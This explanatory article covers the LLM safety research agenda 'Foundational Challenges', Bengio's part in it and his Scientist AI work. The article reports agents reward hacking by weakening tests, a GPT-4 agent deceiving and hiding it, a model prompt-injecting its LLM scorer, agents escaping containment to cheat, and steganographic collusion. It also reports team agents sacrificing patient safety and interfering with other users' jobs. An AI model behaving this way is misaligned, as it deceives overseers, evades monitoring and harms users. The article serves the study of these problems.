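# Yoshua Bengio and the research agenda "Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models"

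## What the paper is and what part Bengio had in it

Yoshua Bengio is a computer scientist at the University of Montreal. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build advanced AI people can trust, as AFP reported in The Korea Times, *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

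Bengio co-authored *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) with Anwar, Saparov and 39 others. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers first train to predict text and then adapt to follow instructions or carry out tasks. The paper is a research agenda that describes 18 unsolved problems in making LLMs safe and in showing that they are safe, and poses more than 200 research questions about these problems.

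Anwar and colleagues posted the agenda on the preprint server arXiv on 15 April 2024. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) accepted it less than five months later. In its daily digest for 3 September, TMLR (2024) listed the paper with a Survey Certification and an Expert Certification, two labels the journal gives to some accepted papers.

The text is about 100 pages long, not counting references, and the authors did not expect most people to read all of it. They made each question roughly large enough for a dissertation. In a 2024 post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, Krueger and Anwar described their typical reader as a first-year doctoral student new to the subject.

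Anwar and colleagues sort the 18 problems into three categories. Seven concern the scientific understanding of LLMs. Researchers cannot yet explain in-context learning (a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt without changing its parameters), reliably measure what a model can do, predict what a larger one will do, or characterise how models reason. The other three concern LLM-agents (models set up to pursue a goal over many steps, usually with tools), the behaviour of several agents together, and the trade-off between safety and performance.

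Six problems concern how developers build and release models: pretraining, the initial large-scale training on text; finetuning, the smaller training afterwards that shapes behaviour; evaluation; interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings; attacks through the prompt; and attacks through the training data. The last five are sociotechnical, meaning they depend on people and institutions as well as technology: whose values a model should follow, malicious use, trustworthiness, economic disruption and governance.

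The paper is therefore weighted heavily toward technical problems, as the authors acknowledge. They also concede that giving social problems a separate section hides how much those problems are part of the technical ones, but they did so to help a wide audience navigate the paper.

Other lists of this kind already existed. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Dario Amodei and colleagues, 2016) and *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021) did not focus on LLMs. OpenAI and Anthropic had published plans that focused on LLMs, but Anwar and colleagues fault these for concentrating on the directions each company already favoured.

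### Alignment, safety and assurance

The agenda defines three terms in its title that many writers use loosely, including alignment and safety. A system is aligned if it is trying to behave as its developer intends, whether or not it succeeds. It is safe if it is unlikely to contribute to unplanned, undesirable harm.

Suppose a developer builds an LLM-agent to carry out office requests faithfully, and a hospital technician asks it to free some disk space. The agent finds a folder named "old", concludes that the technician would want it gone, and deletes the only copy of last year's scans. The agent was aligned, because it was trying to do what its developer intended, but it was also unsafe. A model that disregards its developer's wishes but can only suggest film titles, on the other hand, may be misaligned and fairly harmless.

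The word "trying" can be read in two ways. The definition goes back to a 2018 essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who meant that an aligned system aims at "whatever the developer wants", even if it is mistaken about what that is. On a stricter reading, the system must aim at the particular things the developer actually wants. The hospital agent would probably fail the stricter test, because nobody wanted the scans deleted. Anwar and colleagues write that they are ambivalent between the two readings. Their definition also refers only to the developer. They call conflict between developers and other stakeholders very important, but leave it out of the definition.

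Assurance is any way of providing evidence that a system is safe or aligned. Anwar and colleagues give four examples: scientific understanding of the system, tests of its behaviour, explanations of its behaviour or internal processing, and responsible practice by the developer. They emphasize understanding most. Engineers can show that a bridge or an aircraft is safe because they know the physics, and Anwar and colleagues doubt that anyone could do so by testing alone. They regard LLMs as complex systems whose behaviour can change in unexpected ways, so a model that passes every test may still behave differently later.

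### What the authors chose and what they left out

To enter the agenda, a problem had to be unambiguous, ready for researchers to start on, and important for present models or those soon to come. In their discussion of limitations, Anwar and colleagues describe the listed problems as imminent and "relatively undisputed".

This rule excluded speculative risks. "Foundational Challenges" refers readers interested in them to other work, including a 2020 survey of threats to human existence that Krueger wrote with Andrew Critch. The omission therefore doesn't mean that Krueger, at least, disbelieves in such risks.

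They also left out several lines of research on purpose, including the development of AI systems whose safety can be proved or verified, and agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to be an agent. The agenda does not cover AI that is not built on language either, such as image generators, models for biology, recommender systems and robots, though the authors think the safety of those systems is highly important and ask others to draw up similar lists. They said they concentrated on LLMs because research interest had surged, companies were quickly turning the models into products, and LLMs were central among general-purpose models.

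The selection rule made it easier for 42 people from different fields to put their names to one document. It also meant the document could become dated, since a risk that looked speculative in April 2024 might not two years later. Anwar and colleagues expected some of this, warning that progress in LLMs might sidestep some problems, change the form of others and create new ones.

Near the end, the authors say they also wrote the agenda to rebut a view that many academics had come to hold after the success of LLMs, that influential research now required the budgets of large companies. They call alignment and safety "ripe fields for contributions by academic researchers".

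Some of the questions support this better than others. A student with modest equipment can study which learning algorithm a small model applies to the examples in its prompt, but changing how a large model is pretrained costs far more. One governance question on the agenda's project website is how public control over computing power could help independent scientists find flaws in LLMs, which suggests that a shortage of resources does hold them back.

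### Who did the work

David Krueger and Anwar say that Anwar, then a second-year doctoral student of Krueger's at the University of Cambridge, conceived and led the project and did a large part of the research, writing and editing. Symbols beside the authors' names identify 14 as major contributors and 16, including Bengio and Krueger, as advisers. The other 11 made smaller contributions.

The public record shows only this advisory role for Bengio. The label is broad, because Krueger, who supervised the lead author and presented the paper in public, has the same symbol. It would be a mistake to read any particular claim in the agenda as Bengio's personal view. Krueger and Anwar themselves warned that their forum post might not reflect their co-authors' views.

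Bengio's influence is easier to see in the paper's citations. The introduction supports its case for urgency partly by citing *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, a 2023 paper that Bengio led and wrote with Hinton and many others. They warned of large-scale social harm, malicious use and an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous systems, and asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. *Science* published a later version in 2024. Krueger also co-authored that paper, so Bengio may not be the reason the introduction cites it.

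### Bengio's own programme

By the time the agenda came out, Bengio was already pursuing a different approach. In his talk *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment* on 10 December 2023, Bengio (2023) planned to spend about two thirds of the time on how one might get numerical safety guarantees from Bayesian posteriors. A posterior is the probability someone should give a statement after updating their earlier beliefs on the available data. The agenda, by contrast, mostly calls for a qualitative understanding of LLMs, which its authors expect to survive rapid changes in the models better than measurements would.

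In May 2024, a month after the agenda appeared, Bengio published *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* with David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and others. The paper proposes combining a mathematical model of how an AI system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the model. The agenda had left out this kind of research on provable safety.

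In February 2025, Bengio and another group of co-authors proposed "Scientist AI", a system that would be very good at understanding the world and have no goals in it. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness, and affordances, meaning the actions open to a system. Scientist AI is supposed to have as much intelligence as possible and little of the other two. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compares it to a psychologist who can study a sociopath without acting like one. Its most immediate use would be as a guardrail that estimates whether an action proposed by an untrusted AI agent is likely to cause harm.

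Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) set out the formal case in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their system works in three stages.

1. Software converts raw text into statements and records most of them as claims by someone ("this author wrote X on this date"). It reserves plain factual form for direct measurements, completed computations, proven statements and hypotheses whose truth is still unknown.
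2. A neural network, the Predictor, learns to estimate the probability that a statement is true given other statements. A second component can suggest intermediate statements, much like the steps of a proof sketch, and the Predictor then averages over them.
3. Separate code decides whether to release an answer. It asks the Predictor how much the release would raise the odds of a harm that the designers have specified, and withholds the answer if the increase reaches a set threshold.

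The central condition is that developers never reward the Predictor during training for the consequences of its own answers, though they may train it to forecast the consequences of actions. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence invariance. It rules out the usual practice of rewarding a model for responses that users like. They think that practice teaches a model to steer people.

They then prove a bound. Call a Predictor dangerous if releasing its answers, with the guardrail in place, would raise the odds of the specified harm beyond a fixed limit, compared with a system that never answers. Group all possible Predictors into bands according to how well they score on the training objective. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training starts, and suppose that training never multiplies the share within a band by more than a factor *C*. Then, at every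 step of training,

probability that the Predictor is dangerous ≤ *C* × *R*.

The proof takes a few lines. The dangerous share in each band is at most *C* × *R*, so the average over all bands is too. The strength of the guarantee therefore depends mainly on whether *C* and *R* are small. For *R*, Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 critical turns for each of 100 users. If one Predictor in a hundred made each error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of −20,000.

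Bengio and colleagues call that number illustrative, and their theorem does not assume independence. The number is still the weakest part of the argument, because the same parameters produce every answer of a neural network, so one systematic misunderstanding of what harms people could cause thousands of these errors at once. They argue similarly that *C* is small because training contains no signal that favours dangerous Predictors and so should concentrate on them only by accident. They accept that nobody can compute either quantity directly. They suggest searching for dangerous Predictors within narrow bands, which could refute a claim that *R* is small but not confirm it. For readers who doubt the assumption about *C*, they offer a weaker result that does not need it but holds only in the limit of ample computing power.

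Other gaps are practical. The first stage has a set of requirements but no finished algorithm. Many answers that are each acceptable could together cause harm, so every deployment needs a further argument about the whole sequence. The theorem doesn't cover human misuse, honest mistakes, or the safety of agents built on the Predictor. *AI Safety* (September 2026) presents Scientist AI as one component in a larger structure of independent checks and operational controls, which seems a fair reading of what the theorem can support.

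The agenda and Bengio's Scientist AI proposal partly share an explanation of why models become misaligned. Anwar and colleagues report a widespread belief that pretraining produces misaligned models mainly because the models imitate huge collections of text, some of it undesirable. On the project website, they ask for better ways to find harmful data, remove it or offset its effects. Bengio would keep such text but have the system learn from it as evidence about the people who wrote it.

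The two programmes differ more over whether safety reduces performance. Anwar and colleagues consider trade-offs between safety and performance typically unavoidable in engineering, and Krueger and Anwar add that agents are likely to outcompete AI tools that have no goals. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety", since the honesty that makes the Predictor useful also makes deception unlikely. Even if that is right, it does not address Krueger and Anwar's point about competition. A guardrail that withholds answers makes a system somewhat less useful, and many customers want a system that acts. LawZero says its current research is moving towards agentic extensions, so the harder part of the dispute, which concerns systems that act, is still open.

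There is little sign that the agenda shaped this programme. The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* but not the agenda.

LawZero has grown quickly since it started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers (Be Giant, *How to keep AI in check?*). A joint declaration by Canada and Germany identified its work as a possible area of cooperation (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). On 16 September 2026, LawZero announced that the two governments had committed up to C$300 million (LawZero, 2026). Soltys (2026) reported in *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* that the money will pay for a Berlin office and a partnership to secure computing power in Canada.

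Bengio's public statements became sharper over the same months. On 11 September, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, he discussed recent incidents in which agents had escaped containment to cheat on tasks and had coordinated on goals that nobody had given them. On 8 October, in the open letter *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'* (2026), he admitted to years of motivated reasoning about the dangers of his own field and called on staff who put safety first to resign from the leading companies.

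His name also appears on later lists of open problems. In 2025 he joined the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which divides the field into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling them after release. The same year he co-authored a paper on 16 technical problems of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Its lead author, Stephen Casper, was one of the agenda's 14 major contributors.

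## Gaps in the scientific understanding of language models

To assure a model's safety, a developer needs to know what it can do in situations nobody has tried, but tests show only what it did in the situations tested. Anwar and colleagues base the first category of their agenda on this gap. They care about capabilities because a more capable model can do more harm if it is misaligned, and because a model needs some capabilities, such as recognising an ambiguous request, to be safe.

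| Challenge | What researchers lack |
|---|---|
| In-context learning | An account of how a model picks up a task from its prompt, and which tasks it can pick up |
| Capabilities | An agreed definition of a capability, and a way to infer one from limited tests |
| Effects of scale | A method for predicting which abilities a larger model will gain |
| Reasoning | Knowledge of the mechanism and its limits |
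| LLM-agents | Reliable control and monitoring of systems that act for long periods on vague instructions |
| Several agents together | Grounds for expecting agents that are safe alone to be safe in a group |
| Safety-performance trade-offs | Measures of what safety costs, and knowledge of which costs are unavoidable |

### What it means for a model to be capable of something

Researchers usually credit a model with a capability when it does well on a benchmark, a fixed collection of test questions. The result depends heavily on which questions the benchmark includes. For example, researchers who used different samples of questions reached conflicting conclusions about whether LLMs can work out what people believe. A low score may mean that the model lacks the capability, that it misunderstood the task, or that safety training suppressed an ability it still has.

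Anwar and colleagues propose three ways to define a capability more exactly. They write the first as *f*|<sub>*A*</sub> ≈ *g*, meaning that model *f* has capability *g* over domain *A*. Here *g* is a function that does the task correctly, such as addition, and *A* is the set of inputs on which the model reliably matches *g*.

Suppose a tester draws 300 pairs of whole numbers at random from 0 to 999, and a model adds every pair correctly. If the model's true error rate over that range is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>, which drops below 5% once *p* passes about 1%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the model gets at most about 1% of the million possible pairs wrong.

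That still allows about 10,000 wrong answers, and they could be clustered. A model that failed whenever the first number was between 500 and 509 would pass the same test about one time in twenty. The result also gives no information about four-digit numbers, because the tester didn't sample any.

LLMs have hidden gaps in their abilities of a kind that nobody would seriously expect in a human pupil, such as trouble only with numbers from 500 to 509. GPT-4 was markedly worse at a counting task when the right answer was a less probable number such as 83 than when it was 100. Anwar and colleagues say that the capabilities of LLMs may have a different "shape" from human ones, and they warn against carelessly using tests designed for people on LLMs. Mathematical guarantees can sometimes extend a conclusion from tested inputs to nearby untested ones, but someone has to prove that they apply to the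 model in question.

Under the second definition, a capability is a function that some part of the network computes. If a circuit (a connected part of the network) can add, the model is capable of addition, even if that circuit is never active during a test. This definition is useful for dangerous capabilities because safety training may leave their circuits in place, and later finetuning may reactivate them. But researchers can't yet reliably find circuits in large models.

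The third definition comes from psychometrics, the measurement of human mental abilities. Researchers test many models on many questions, look for a few underlying factors that explain the differences in the models' scores, and count each factor as a capability. But a statistical factor may not correspond to any ability a person would recognise, and a plausible label could mislead developers. Researchers have since pursued the broader idea of latent capabilities. A 2025 chart by Zhou and colleagues, reproduced by Arb Research, tracks 18 of them from GPT-3 to o1, a later OpenAI model.

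The hardest claim to support in assurance is that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Even when testers fail to draw out an ability, a better prompt or a little finetuning might reveal it. The second definition seems the best suited to such a claim, but it is also the furthest from practical use.

Forecasting a future model's capabilities is harder still. As developers add data, parameters and computing power, a model's average error at predicting text falls along a smooth curve, which researchers call a scaling law, but particular abilities can appear suddenly. One explanation is that a task may need several skills at once. If a task needs ten independent skills and a model gets each right 80% of the time, it completes the task 11% of the time. If each skill improves to 95%, it completes the task 60% of the time. A forecaster who knew the ten skills could have predicted this increase,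 but nobody has such a list for most tasks of interest.

### In-context learning

A prompt can also change what a model can do. For example, a model that can add can also multiply once a user explains in detail how to do so using addition. It is unclear whether such a prompt brings out an ability the model already had or gives it a new one. To find out, researchers would need to know how in-context learning works, and Anwar and colleagues describe two competing accounts of it.

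On the pattern-matching account, the model learned many tasks and heuristics during training, and the examples in the prompt help it find the right one. Three examples of English words with their French equivalents would make the model retrieve "translate into French". This explains learning from examples of familiar tasks well, but it doesn't explain as easily how models learn from feedback during a conversation, learn several tasks in sequence, or pick up a task unlike anything in their training data.

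According to the learned-optimisation account, training produces a learning algorithm inside the network that runs on the contents of the prompt. Theorists have shown that a transformer (the network design behind most LLMs) with 2*L* layers can simulate *L* steps of gradient descent, the standard training procedure, on a small neural network. In experiments, transformers have also solved simple statistical problems this way, though researchers disagree about which algorithm they run even on linear regression, which only involves fitting a straight-line relationship. The evidence is weaker for real language models. When the agenda was written, nobody had established whether ordinary training on text produces such an algorithm.

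In 2025 Daniel Wurgaft, Ekdeep Singh Lubana and others tried to reconcile the two accounts in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. They trained small transformers on mixtures of simple tasks and compared them with two ideal learners, one that recognises tasks from training and one that can handle new tasks of the same family. The transformers' behaviour shifted between these two strategies, and the researchers could predict the shift from each strategy's complexity and how well it fitted the data. This suggests each account may be right under different conditions, though the tasks were again much simpler than language.

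A language model might do anything if given the right prompt, which would be a safety problem. Petrov and colleagues proved in 2024 that a fairly small transformer can approximate any continuous function if given a suitable prompt. If the same held for commercial models, no amount of safety finetuning could rule out jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. The proof uses hand-built parameters and unrealistically long prompts, so it doesn't show that real models have this property.

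### Reasoning

In 2024 researchers still disagreed about whether LLMs would ever reason well. Anwar and colleagues sketched one curve on which larger models solve ever harder problems and another on which they stop improving at some fundamental limit. They also noted that apparent progress might reflect data contamination, where test problems had appeared in the training data. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recalls that people mocked leading models a few years earlier because they couldn't multiply consistently.

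Results in mathematics have since made the question outdated. In February 2026 the organisers of a challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to have their models solve ten research-level questions, which mathematicians had chosen because they were unlikely to be in the training data. The models solved more than half, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). On 20 May OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample to a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes the conjecture as simple to explain and mathematically deep.

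In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In October it published results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the share of full solutions at 63%, with special cases solved in another 27%. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so the model was doing much more than searching for exceptions. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes both the Navier–Stokes and the Riemann results.

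How the models do this is much less clear. OpenAI published its prompts and compressed summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the October proofs. Leech and colleagues object to OpenAI calling these summaries "reasoning traces". Even a full trace would be text the model wrote, which may not accurately describe the computation that produced the answer.

In theory, a transformer can't solve some fairly simple problems in a single pass, such as checking whether a path connects two points in a network. If it can write down intermediate steps, it can in principle solve far more, including every problem that an ordinary algorithm can solve in polynomial time. These results help explain why models do better when they work step by step, but they don't show which methods models learn in training. The agenda's direct evidence about those methods comes from GPT-2 and LLaMA, two relatively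 weak models. One team found traces of a tree of reasoning steps in them while they solved simple artificial problems.

The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis shows that people can sometimes do without an explanation. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later, the volunteers who maintain Lean's mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof, having run several independent checkers on the proof (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) points out that these checks establish that the code proves the theorem but do not explain the proof. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) had already argued, after the October release, for keeping human understanding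 at the centre of mathematics.

The mathematicians had strong assurance about one output but almost none about the model, which was enough because they only needed the proof to be correct. Few of the tasks that people give to LLMs have a program that can check the output this way. For example, no program can certify that a business plan is honest or that a deleted folder was unwanted.

### Agents acting alone

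The lack of a checker is more serious for LLM agents because they act on their answers. People tell an agent what they want changed and leave out most of what should stay the same. The hospital technician who asked for more disk space did not think to add that last year's scans should be kept. Anwar and colleagues suggest that agents could ask questions when they are unsure, or choose actions that change as little as possible. Both remedies need an agent that can tell when it is unsure, and the agent in the hospital example had no doubt about its wrong conclusion.

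Clearer instructions would not prevent reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture. For example, a coding agent rewarded when its program passes tests can earn the reward by weakening the tests. Pursuing a goal can also lead a system to deceive. In one experiment, a GPT-4 agent kept deceiving and tried to hide it after researchers told it that the conduct was illegal.

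An agent may learn to exploit the automated monitors meant to oversee it. One researcher finetuned a model on explanations of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text another model will read. When the model later learned that another LLM would score its work, it attacked the scorer instead of doing the task. Anwar and colleagues consider this preliminary evidence and want researchers to test monitors as if the monitored agent were an adversary.

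### Agents in groups

Agents that each behave well alone may still do badly together. One reason is correlated failure. Pretraining is so expensive that many agents run on the same few models, which makes them likely to make the same mistake at the same time. Two experiments from autumn 2026 show how this can happen without malice or malfunction.

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), agents that had received a shared warning kept avoiding the emptier of two roads. Of the 240 human participants, 129 averaged under 60 minutes, and none of the agents did. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had to spread their requests over services with limited capacity. Groups wasted more capacity when all nine agents received the same random number than when each received a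 different one, although the overall rate of choosing each service was nearly the same in both cases. Anwar and colleagues had asked whether giving agents different "personalities" would protect against correlated failures, and in this setting even an arbitrary difference in the prompt helped.

Responsibility can also get lost when agents divide up a job. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. The manager split the work into eight parts, and the coders could not message each other. In the main task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal.

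The instructions required a program that caught at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so reaching 95% meant treating at least 27 of them. Treating only those 27 and discharging everyone else would cost $1,445 per patient. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents sacrificed.

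Teams of agents sacrificed safety more often than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program detected sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 and 1 for the two weaker models. On a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. A developer could not have predicted either result from the model's behaviour alone.

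Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Another Claude model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. When the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours, the average gap across all five models fell from 24 points to 4, so the behaviours accounted for 84% of it. This is a statistical association, and it was much weaker for the recommender, where the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

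Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and give one coder authority over the whole system's safety, including the right to change any file. Two important limits are that the study covers only Claude models and that it treats the single agent's choice as the aligned one, although the instructions also asked for low costs. That standard seems reasonable when deaths are weighed against a budget, but it would be harder to defend in a less extreme case.

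The agents in those teams shared a goal. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) instead gave each agent its own user and made the users compete for a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a place in the queue for a software release. The study ran 77 scenarios with up to five models and compared each team with a single coordinator that served all the users.

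The coordinator generally did better. When researchers' agents shared a computing budget, teams running on Claude Opus 5 completed work worth 30% of the best achievable value, compared with 64% for the coordinator. Teams that couldn't communicate managed 7%. Larger teams were more passive. As team size rose from 4 to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents, by contrast, stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Opus 5 agents never did so. Runs with such interference usually scored higher overall, so a group's total score can hide how its agents treat individual users.

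Some failures had simple causes. In the group orders and bookings, one user made a special request, which the coordinator honoured about twice as often as the teams did. The agent that placed the final order had almost always been sent the request, but it had the message in view in only 47% to 67% of cases, because it could check out before reading its messages. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 cases with checkout blocked until the agent had read everything, and 73% succeeded, compared with 46% of cases rerun without that change. In the clinic, more precise booking instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%.

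Those results make the problem look partly like ordinary bad design, which engineers can fix once they find it. But the remedies differed between settings, and the coordinator could see every user's request. Agents that meet on the open internet will often have neither a coordinator nor a common platform to enforce such rules.

Anwar and colleagues also discuss the risk that agents may collude through steganography, which means hiding messages in innocent-looking text. One team found that LLM-agents could develop steganography even when explicitly told not to, if covert communication helped them with their task. A monitor can't detect a perfectly hidden message without the secret key. Developers could restrict what agents can tell each other, but that would also make the agents less useful.

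### Safety-performance trade-offs

That restriction on communication involves a trade-off between safety and performance. Anwar and colleagues give other examples: making an assistant less harmful can make it less helpful, and some safety finetuning makes a model's answers less varied. They say the evidence is mixed on how far such trade-offs can be avoided. Constitutional AI, which trains a model partly on its own critiques of its answers, improved both helpfulness and harmlessness compared with the standard method. Other researchers argue that some trade-offs are fundamental.

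Krueger considers these trade-offs central to the risk that AI poses to humanity's survival. In his forum post with Anwar, he argues that the trade-offs will probably persist for the foreseeable future, which makes it harder for developers to coordinate and means that technical research alone won't be enough. Krueger (2023) gave the economic reason in a talk the year before, *Sociotechnical AI safety*, where he said that safety is expensive and also a common good, so companies have too little incentive to invest in it. A developer that accepts a weaker product for the sake of safety bears the full loss but shares the benefit with everyone.

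*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* uses the phrase "safety-performance trade-offs" instead of the more common "alignment tax", partly because "tax" suggests that a developer who pays it will get alignment. A commenter on the forum post replied that the new phrase has much the same fault, because many people would take it to mean that researchers already know how to make systems safe and only have to give up some performance. The commenter was mainly worried about people in AI governance who would never read the caveats, and suggested wording closer to a trade-off between performance and a "lower bound on risk".

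Krueger called this a really interesting point but still thought the term was acceptable. He had introduced it in slides that included a paperweight as an example of an "AI system" that maximises safety. The paperweight shows that anyone can have complete safety by giving up all performance, but it doesn't answer the commenter's objection, which concerns systems that people would want to use. For a system capable enough to do a skilled person's job, the lowest risk that anyone knows how to achieve may still be too high.

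## Weaknesses in the methods for training, testing and securing models

The methods available for training, testing and securing a model limit how far a developer can reduce that risk. Anwar and colleagues describe six challenges with these methods in the second category of their agenda.

| Challenge | Where the methods fall short |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | Models pick up unwanted behaviour from web text, and filters miss much of the harmful material |
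| Finetuning | Safety training often leaves harmful capabilities in place, and its effects are hard to predict |
| Evaluation | Scores depend on the wording of the prompt, leaked test questions and biased judges |
| Interpretability | An explanation may not match what the model actually computes |
| Jailbreaks and prompt injection | Hostile input can override a developer's restrictions |
| Data poisoning | Nobody can reliably detect or remove a flaw that an attacker has planted |

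### Pretraining

In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a racist forum post just as much as a careful encyclopedia entry. A model that has only been pretrained can therefore repeat stereotypes, invent facts, leak private information and explain how to commit crimes. Collecting more text doesn't help, because the amount of harmful text grows in proportion.

The filters that developers used in 2024 to remove harmful text from pretraining data were crude. They relied on hand-written rules or narrowly trained classifiers, which missed harm that depends on context and removed a disproportionate amount of text by and about marginalised groups. Some disturbing text also has to stay, since a model should know that slavery and genocide happened. Anwar and colleagues were interested in an alternative in which the developer keeps the harmful text, tags passages as good or bad during pretraining,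 and then always runs the finished model with the "good" tag.

Filtering has since produced some of the best results on any of the six challenges. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), with and without text related to biological threats. More than 90% of documents passed a keyword search and needed no further review. In one version, a small classifier judged some of the rest. In the strictest version, the researchers deleted everything the search had flagged, about 8% of the pretraining documents. Filtering with the classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

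The filtered models did no better than chance on one form of a test of this knowledge, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They then tried to restore the knowledge by finetuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models still resisted relearning it after 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods that developers apply after pretraining.

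This is less impressive in absolute terms, because the attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run it for that long can run it for longer. They expect getting good data to be the larger obstacle for an attacker. Filtering also gives little protection when a model can look things up. When the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models used it. Circuit breaking, a finetuning method that disrupts a model's processing of harmful material, helped here, but none of the defences they tested withstood finetuning combined with supplied passages.

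In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. Filtering worked better as models grew, but even the largest model in the study was far smaller than commercial models.

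Both studies concern knowledge, and filtering seems to work less well on behaviour. Other researchers found that filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models learn precise facts from a small number of documents, whereas a tendency such as toxicity doesn't depend on precise knowledge and can emerge even after filtering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired, similarly finds filtering more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. Filtering can make a model safer without making it better aligned, as the agenda uses those terms.

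Ordinary practice lags behind this research. According to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), most developers still use simple filters that remove a small amount of material, such as explicit profanity or pages from particular web addresses. The developers of the Beam model removed sexual content and sensitive personal information but left tailored detection of individual harms to future work (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026).

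### Finetuning

Developers mostly rely on finetuning to correct flaws left by pretraining. Several researchers have argued that finetuning only adds a thin wrapper around capabilities the model already has. One team found that it changed a model's predictions for only a very small fraction of tokens, mainly those related to safety disclaimers and conversational style. Others recovered supposedly forgotten abilities with special prompts or a little more finetuning. Anwar and colleagues think the evidence favours the thin-wrapper view, though they note that finetuning has sometimes added new capabilities.

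An experiment in *Deep Ignorance* gives unusually direct support to the superficial account. O'Brien and colleagues took models that had learned about biological threats, suppressed the knowledge with circuit breaking, and then finetuned them on unrelated Wikipedia text. The suppression quickly stopped working. Filtered models given the same finetuning did not gain the knowledge, so it must have remained in the other models after circuit breaking rather than come from the Wikipedia text.

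A model's refusal is weak evidence that a capability has been removed, and a developer can't suppress a harmful capability that nobody has discovered. Anwar and colleagues suggested compressing models, or training smaller ones to copy them, in the hope that obscure abilities would be lost in the process.

Finetuning also generalises unpredictably. Developers do most of it in English, and its effects usually carry over to other languages, but they may not carry over to languages with little training data. Adding a few training examples from a new setting does not reliably produce good behaviour there. Training a model on failures that testers have found is similarly unreliable, because testers find few of them and the model may learn a superficial feature of those examples instead of the intended behaviour.

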